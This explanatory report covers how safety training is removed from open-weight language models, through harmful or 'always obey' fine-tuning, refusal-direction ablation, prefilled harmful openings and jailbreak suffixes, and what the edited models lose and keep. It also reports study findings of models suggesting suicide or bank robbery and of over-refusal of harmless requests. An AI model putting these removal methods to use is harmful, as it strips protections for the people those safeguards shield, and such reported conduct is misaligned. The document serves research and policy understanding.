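# Removing safety training from open-weight AI models, and the demand for uncensored versions

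## What is safety training, and what does "uncensored" mean?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published language models this way. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules of conduct. Other people then alter the parameters so that the model refuses less, and publish the altered copy as "uncensored". The original and the altered copy are often free to download from the same website.

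### From raw text to an assistant that refuses

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. They set the strength of the connections between the model's processing nodes, and so determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file containing the weights has the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the company's two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters, in a file of 60.8 GiB.

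The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about chemistry, code and many other subjects, but it is not yet an assistant. If asked a question, it may answer or continue with more questions in the same style.

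Post-training turns the base model into one that answers users. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, then have it produce its own answers and reward the ones people prefer. Safety training is one part of this work, in which developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

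Safety training gives models a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a fairly uneven one. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, they warned about the danger and then supplied the material. When the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed the stated purpose from an openly harmful one to research, the compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from 17 to 42 percent. Two of the 27 models had already had their safety training removed, which lowers the average refusal rate slightly, but the other 25 were ordinary releases.

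Models can also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions it as an ongoing complaint among chatbot users.

Safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact. A model that refuses to explain how to make an explosive may still contain all the relevant chemistry. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI, for example, filtered some hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it can output anything it learned in pretraining, but not the material that was filtered out.

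### What the publisher of weights gives up

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. It can screen what users send and what the model returns, log usage, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also replace a faulty model with an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI had no comparable way to retract. A government can also have access to a closed model withdrawn. *Guardrails Under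 Test* gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, to which the company could withdraw access over a security concern.

The publisher of open weights must rely on the safeguards it put in place before release. It can ship a filter alongside the model, but users can leave the filter switched off. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real obstacle for casual misusers but a weak one for anybody motivated, since copies survive elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges in its own model card that, after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards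 as relatively easy to remove. An open release therefore depends more on safety training than a closed service does, even though the training is much more exposed to tampering.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider could not rebuild such a model from scratch, but could change how it behaves using only the weights.

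### Uncensored models and what people confuse them with

An "uncensored" model is a version whose weights someone has deliberately changed so that it refuses less. Makers of these models use the word themselves, and as a technical label it doesn't imply that the original was politically censored or that the change was wrong. Some makers fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. Others use refusal ablation, known in the community as "abliteration", which edits the weights without further training to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusal. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) drew on 8,608 Hugging Face repositories with labels of this kind. That count includes many repackaged copies, which are existing models that someone has converted into a smaller or easier format and published.

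A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Posing the request as a poem has worked, for example. The weights stay unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals. Sokhansanj also distinguishes jailbreaks from uncensored models. A jailbreak takes skill to write and a provider may patch it, whereas an uncensored model operates without the restrictions by design, for everyone who downloads it.

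A base model is also different from an uncensored model, although it too may answer things an assistant would decline. In 2023, Meta published Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat version with safety training. The base version refuses little because nobody trained it to refuse. Someone who downloads it has not rejected any safety training and may just want a blank starting point for their own.

Accidental weakening of safety training is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes an open-weight assistant on medical notes that contain nothing harmful. The assistant may become more willing to answer harmful requests, and the supplier may never notice. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such regressions. Casper and colleagues cite similar experiments, including 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction-following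 examples and found that their safety behaviour weakened. This is still tampering in the broad technical sense, which covers any change, intended or not, to a released model's weights or internal activations (the values it computes while processing a text) that weakens its safeguards. But the result is not an uncensored model, because nobody set out to make one. Anyone estimating demand from the number of weakened models in circulation has to distinguish accidental weakening from deliberate uncensoring.

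### Three layers of inherited alignment

Anyone who uses or builds on a released model also gets its safety training and habits of conduct, which together make up its inherited alignment. This alignment has at least three layers with different functions, though people tend to argue about it as a single thing to keep or discard.

Refusing harmful requests mainly protects other people from the user, though it can also protect users from themselves. The developer's content policy sets how the model handles sex, politics or subjects that a state censors, and it may serve the developer's reputation or its government more than anyone in the conversation. Conduct, which underlies both, means being honest and not working against the user. Even someone who resents every refusal has a strong interest in good conduct, because they can't rely on a model that lies to them.

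A model can keep following a content policy after its refusals are removed. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with an abliterated copy. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", and the original model refused some questions about the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The abliterated copy refused none of them, but it still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as its own. It also still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese or English. The edit did shift its answers by 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). Those exact figures deserve some caution because Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and chose the scale, and the models were heavily compressed versions, but the answer on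 Taiwan's status does not depend on the scale.

It is also unclear how much of this is policy. Ko tested the same statement on an unedited model from NVIDIA, an American company. The model's probability of agreeing was 0.91 when the statement was written in Simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and 0.06 when the same words were in Traditional characters. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, text about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in Traditional characters. Some of what users experience as censorship may therefore come from the training text, and suppressing refusals probably would not remove it.

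The clearest evidence that a model can lack refusals and keep most of its good conduct comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its makers had filtered refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query. The researchers gave it 44 prompts meant to draw out malice, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Seven percent of its answers met those criteria. They included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but they fell in a few narrow areas and did not show general hostility.

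That evidence comes from a closed model that OpenAI never trained to refuse, so no refusal training was removed. It shows that the layers can exist separately, but not that removing one from a finished model leaves the others unchanged. The same researchers also found that refusal training did little to protect the model's conduct. After fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice, ordinary GPT-4o answered a request for quick money with ideas that included robbing a bank, and helpful-only versions fine-tuned on bad advice behaved badly to a similar degree.

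There is some evidence that removing refusal also changes other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Qwen, alongside an abliterated copy of each. The models predicted each week whether Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall. This task never provoked a refusal, so in principle the edit should not have affected the answers. But the abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Stated confidence went slightly down in Gemma and up in Qwen. The edit clearly changed something other than refusal, though optimism about shares is far from dishonesty, and it would be a stretch to call it a loss of good conduct.

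### Whose wishes are in question

A downstream user is any person or organisation that runs or adapts a model someone else released. These users have quite different stakes in the model they receive.

People who run a model on their own computer encounter its refusals directly, and no developer can see what they ask. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool that automates refusal ablation, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Companies choose open-weight models for reasons that have little to do with refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance, control and sovereignty. A firm that adapts a model for legal drafting has customers to answer to, and it might well want the model to be stricter on some subjects than the original.

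Trailing developers are laboratories or companies that build their own models some months behind the leaders, often using the leaders' published models, outputs or methods. One such method is distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and can in principle pass on habits as well as skills. NVIDIA's documentation for the model that Ko tested lists post-training data generated with Chinese developers' models, though it does not show whether that data affected the answers on Taiwan. Trailing developers have more influence than their number suggests, because they decide what safety training the next set of released models will have.

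The evidence on all of these groups bears on two questions. The first is whether the popularity of uncensored models shows that users and later developers do not want the safety training they inherit, or only that some of them dislike particular parts of it. The second is about tamper-resistant safeguards, which developers would build into the weights to survive attempts at removal. If these safeguards worked, would they change what people can get, or would people who want fewer refusals use a different model?

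## Why is safety training so cheap to remove?

Safety training is cheap to remove because it changes a finished model only slightly, as fine-tuning experiments showed in 2023. Researchers have since found two likely reasons inside the models. The training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and a single internal signal largely determines whether the model refuses.

### What fine-tuning showed in 2023

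Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models were Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service without seeing the weights. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on 330 different requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted the share that scored a 5.

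Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples and to about 80 percent with fifty. The test used new requests of many kinds, so the models had not just memorised the bad answers they were trained on.

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data for harmful content, so the researchers also tried ten harmless examples that trained the model to take on the role of an assistant that always obeys. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the examples.

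Even data not designed to weaken safety training weakened it somewhat. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget earlier lessons as it learns new ones, or that training it to help may conflict with training it to refuse, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers to about 20 percent, but adding more of them didn't lower it further.

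Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed safety training from a model ten times the size of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The 70-billion-parameter version had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones to work alongside them. They spent less than $200 on renting one graphics processor (GPU) and generating the training examples.

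The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 percent, while the fine-tuned model refused five. Refusals also mostly disappeared on another 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the fine-tuning examples. Across all 886 requests, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate was 1.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was 0.63, compared with 0.62 before fine-tuning, so it had evidently kept its general abilities. Refusal counts don't measure whether a harmful answer would work in practice, but Lermen and colleagues were worried enough about misuse to withhold both the weights and the training examples.

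Meta had put a great deal of work into making Llama 2 safe, and OpenAI had done the same for GPT-3.5. Because so little effort undid that work, Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They could not yet say what those changes were.

### The first few words of a reply

Some of the same researchers offered an explanation the next year in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the tokens before it. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to the same 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

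The researchers then tested base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, and the base version of Google's Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and had the model continue it, those rates fell to 2.1 percent and 1.0 percent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who open this way don't usually go on to help. So a developer can make a model look almost completely safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

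Safety-trained models seem to work in much this way. The researchers took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat model's predictions for each token with those of its base version. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it roughly as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

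Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals decline from the first word, because it would be odd to write half of a dangerous answer first. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model produces. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

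This would explain why fine-tuning works so fast, since it only has to make a different opening likely, not alter the model's behaviour across a whole reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's predictions shifted most at the first few tokens. The same explanation may apply to harmless datasets such as Alpaca, since their examples teach a model to start by answering.

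The token-by-token evidence comes from two 7-billion-parameter models, neither of which works through a written policy before replying, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do so. Safety training can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains the model on its examples in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The resulting models were also better at resisting when someone else had written the opening of their reply. But someone who has the weights can also change what the model does later in the reply.

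Evidence also suggests that a model's internal state can still indicate that a reply is harmful while the model continues to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies partway through and inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the longer the reply had run. The state at the last word the model had written separated them much less well.

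### A direction for refusal

That internal state consists of the model's activations. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The list has 1,536 entries in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and 5,120 in a larger one. Just as two numbers define a point on a sheet of paper, 5,120 numbers define a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

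In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

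A made-up model with only two numbers shows the idea. Suppose its activations average (7, 9) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (6, 8), an arrow of length 10, because √(6² + 8²) = 10. Dividing by the length gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way:

r = (0.6, 0.8)

Now take a particular harmful request with the activation x = (10, 5). The projection of x onto r measures how far x reaches in that direction. To find it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

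x · r = (10 × 0.6) + (5 × 0.8) = 10

Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

x − (x · r) r = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3)

The new point's projection onto r is (4 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.8) = 0, so nothing is left along r. The component at right angles to r is unchanged. In a real model, that component would include most of what the activations encode about the request, such as its subject and language. Adding the direction has the opposite effect. Adding (6, 8) to the average harmless activation, (1, 1), gives (7, 9), the average for harmful requests.

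Arditi and colleagues tried both changes on all 13 models. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. One refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The paper was so influential because these results suggested that the direction helps cause refusal. A signal that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to switch it both off and on.

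Another experiment supports this. Some jailbreaks work by adding a string of near-gibberish to a request. In a small Qwen model, one such string lowered the model's activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The experiment tested only one jailbreak string on one model, so it is only weak evidence.

Some models still refused many requests after the direction was removed. On a separate test of 159 harmful requests, Qwen models with the direction removed complied with 78 to 84 percent. Llama-2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent, but with only 4 to 23 percent when Meta's standard written instructions came before the request. Arditi and colleagues also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect. The direction might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple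 name.

Refusal ablation, or abliteration, makes this removal permanent.

### One direction, several or a cone?

The single-direction claim drew challenges almost at once. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure, rather than a comparison of averages, to search for directions that control refusal when added or removed. They found many such directions, which formed cones.

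A cone is the set of all arrows made by mixing a few basic arrows in positive amounts. On a sheet of paper, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a cone that fills the quarter of the page between them, which includes the arrow (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five basic arrows in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest arrows in a cone worked less well as the number of basic arrows grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more basic arrows.

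These directions might all act on the same underlying mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even when two directions are perpendicular, removing one early in the model could weaken the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others anywhere in the model, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the original single direction.

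Another worry is that an optimiser can find controls that the model never uses in normal operation. To test this, the researchers built jailbreak strings to suppress one of the new directions through the model's input. The strings worked 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing that direction outright, so input text can influence it. But the search had optimised every direction for the same target answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed other kinds of mechanisms.

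In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal. Smaller directions, which corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

Some of the evidence against a single refusal direction is weaker than it looks. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the direction controlling refusals in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had sizeable values in many of its coordinates, and took this as a sign that refusal does not sit in a single direction. But a single direction can have sizeable values in every coordinate, as (0.6, 0.8) does.

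Two 2026 studies at least partly support the simpler picture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, separated refusal into 11 types. Some involved harm, and others involved requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. In the Gemma model they mapped, each type had its own direction. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

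Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and only the manner of refusing varied. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced short, confused replies. Geometry partly explains the similar effects, since moving 10 units along one direction also moves 5 along another if their similarity is 0.5. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features. They found a core that all the types shared, along with many features specific to one style or subject.

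Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still declined 30 to 50 percent of the requests they had previously refused for reasons other than safety. Removing a component common to all 11 types of refusal suppressed refusal broadly.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably in two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more helped little. Several different directions each worked about equally well. When a model was told to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, five directions were not enough to capture the behaviour.

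Much of the dispute comes from confusing how a model represents refusal with how much of that representation someone has to disturb to stop the model refusing. There is good evidence that the representation has many dimensions, but Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this does not show anyone needs to remove many of them. In the small and medium-sized models that researchers have studied most closely, removing one is often enough to suppress most safety refusals. The additional dimensions matter more for designing defences, because protecting one may leave others open to attack.

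### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the refusal direction does not carry all of a model's information about what is harmful, so removing it need not leave the model unable to recognize harm. At the last token of a user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. At this later point, harmful requests that the model was going to accept grouped with the harmless ones.

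Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

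A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong raised the good objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the test may show that the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction probably works at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that usually signal refusal, and that whether models have any deeper concept of declining is an open question. Their explanation fits fairly well with the finding that safety training mostly shapes the opening of a reply.

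When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal of harmfulness barely changed, but the models stopped acting on it. *HARC* (2026) also describes the signals for harmfulness and refusal as separable, and proposes training that ties them together.

The significance of the harmfulness signal is less certain. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that performed as well as or better than a dedicated safety filter. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which covers 15 models, reports that such detectors do no better than checking whether the model refuses, when compared at the same false alarm rate. It also cites an argument by Li and colleagues that signals of this kind can reflect the wording of a request. So a signal that survives fine-tuning does not prove that the model has a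 rich understanding of harm.

### What removal costs now

Removing a model's refusals doesn't require repeating the long, expensive pretraining that gave the model its knowledge. The model also partly learned to refuse during pretraining. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a fair number of requests and that safety training appears to amplify this tendency. If so, removing refusals weakens a tendency that existed before safety training strengthened it.

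The cost of removing safety training has fallen quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing time needed at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Lermen and colleagues spent up to $200 in 2023. The following year Arditi and colleagues put the cost of their method at under $5, and *Badllama 3* reported fine-tuning for under $2.50. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the $200 budget included making the training examples, but the downward trend is clear. Much of the saving came from general-purpose fine-tuning methods that businesses use to adapt models for ordinary work, so it would be hard to make removal expensive again without also raising the cost of that work.

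The skill required has fallen as well. In 2023 a person had to assemble harmful questions and answers and know how to run a training job. Refusal ablation needs no harmful answers and no training, and tools such as Heretic now automate it. Most people who want an uncensored model can download one that someone else has made. When Arditi and colleagues introduced their ablation method, they argued that it made removing safety training only marginally easier, since fine-tuning already worked. They were right about what was already possible, but their argument understates how much convenience matters to people who would never have run a fine-tuning job.

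Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models, all with at most 32 billion parameters, and found that safety training was harder to remove from the newer release in some pairs but not in all.

Much less is known about the largest models. The largest of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters, and they cautioned that the finding might not hold at greater scale. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where extra internal circuitry might separate directions that act together in small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is bigger than any model in these studies. Some evidence suggests that size offers little protection. Young cites a 2026 study of 24 open models by Hadetskyi and colleagues, in which susceptibility to ablation depended on the particular model, not its size. A larger model does need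 more memory to run and edit, so the hardware costs more even if the edit is no harder.

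## What does a model lose, and what does it keep, when its refusals are removed?

Removing a model's refusals usually preserves nearly all of its general knowledge, though the model can lose some reasoning ability. It answers many more harmful requests, but the quality of those answers still depends on its capabilities. Much less is known about the effects on its honesty and judgement, because hardly anyone has tested them.

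### Knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning

Removing a model's refusals barely changes its knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports the scores of six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Removing the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than one percentage point. The sixth model's score fell from 74.7 to 72.6 percent; after removing a random direction, it scored 74.8 percent. With only 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point, so even this drop may be partly noise.

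Removing refusals seems to hurt truthfulness more than general knowledge. *I Bet Abliteration's Cost Was Sloppy Implementation*, a LessWrong post, follows an earlier test by the same writer of an abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. People had downloaded that copy more than 200,000 times. It scored 83.8 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, against 84.4 for the original. The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. When the model had to pick the one true answer, its score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent. When scored on the probability it assigned to true answers, it fell from 58.3 to 51.4.

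Arditi and colleagues also noticed that TruthfulQA scores fell more than other benchmark scores. Questions about popular falsehoods may be close to subjects that models refuse, so the edit could disturb how a model handles them. Or the edit may make a model more agreeable, and so more likely to repeat what many people believe. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

The losses can be even larger on hard reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) covers four models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The tests included competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Scores fell in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score. With a 20 percent drop, a model that used to solve 60 problems in 100 would solve 48.

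### Why the damage ranges from negligible to severe

One tool for removing refusals can leave a model's abilities intact, while another can cut the same model's mathematics score by a quarter. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) applied three abliteration tools to Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese chat model, and measured its knowledge and its ability to solve multi-step grade-school word problems.

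| Version of the model | Knowledge (MMLU), % | Mathematics (GSM8K), % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| First edit | 66.5 | 52.1 |
| Second edit | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Third edit | 68.0 | 70.5 |

The mathematics scores have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the second edit's apparent gain may be due to chance, but the first edit's loss of 18.8 points is clearly real. The tool that caused this loss barely changed the mathematics score of a model from the French company Mistral, which went from 48.5 to 48.4 percent. The damage therefore depends on the combination of model and edit.

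Removing a model's refusals can harm its other abilities, likely in part because removing the direction associated with refusal removes everything the model represents along it. If the model also uses part of that direction for arithmetic, its arithmetic gets worse. Models probably differ in how much refusal overlaps with other abilities, and edits differ in strength and in which layers they change.

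The measured loss also depends on the kind of test, because small errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete about 82 percent of twenty-step problems without a mistake. If an edit lowers its accuracy per step to 98 percent, it will complete only about 67 percent. A multiple-choice test with one-step questions would show a loss of only one percentage point.

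Makers of uncensored models can also miss the damage their edits cause. A common check compares the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of a reply to harmless prompts. Young's 2026 comparison of older and newer releases found no correlation between this measure and loss of ability across 56 modified models, but a measure covering whole replies did correlate with the loss. Evidently, an edit can damage the later part of an answer without changing how it starts.

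Severe damage was rare in that comparison. Each of the 42 main edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. One further edit lowered a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model's average score by 21 points and its score on one of the coding tests by 53. Four of the eight publicly available versions that Young tested refused less than his own best edits of the same models, and their average scores changed by less than a point. But the Qwen3.5-27B results suggest that an edited model can do well on tests like these and still be less truthful than the original.

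Removing refusals by fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering harmless questions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, then had another model grade their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, though the loss was smaller for larger models. Refusal ablation made little difference to the scores. The decline didn't show up on multiple-choice tests, presumably because they only require the model to pick a letter, not write a good answer.

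Removing refusals also has a benefit. Over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 edited models when he tested them on 350 harmless prompts. Someone who complains that a model keeps declining ordinary requests may think that is worth losing a point or two on a mathematics test.

### Compliance is not competence

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer, but doesn't teach it anything. The answers may also be harmless. Young used a classifier to check the replies in which his main edited models did not refuse, and it labeled a quarter of them not harmful.

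In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and skill separately in three small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They gave each model 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for help with misuse. Suppressing the refusal direction while the models ran raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 (from about 3 to 14 of 30 answers). The average score on the security tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing a random direction gave a security score of 0.47, so most of the gain could be chance. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the same kind of edit lowered all three models' security scores.

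The original models had refused only 17 percent of the security tasks, so they failed mostly because they could not do the work. Training them on 240 examples of similar tasks helped far more than removing refusals did. It raised the average score to 0.87 and ended refusals on those tasks, while unsafe compliance rose only to 0.13. The score of 0.87 may be generous, since the training data were synthetic and the scoring used simple rules. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the original and ablated models each passed one, and the task-trained model passed two.

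This suggests that security professionals who want an uncensored model because ordinary ones refuse legitimate work may get more from a model trained for that work. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because the scored tasks were defensive and the models were tiny. Young also cites experiments closer to misuse, in which abliterated coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

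### Exposed ability grows with the model

Larger models have more ability for the edit to expose. Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. Measuring that directly would take realistic questions about weapons and attacks, paired with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such collection, and publishing one would itself be risky. They used an estimate instead:

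effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons.

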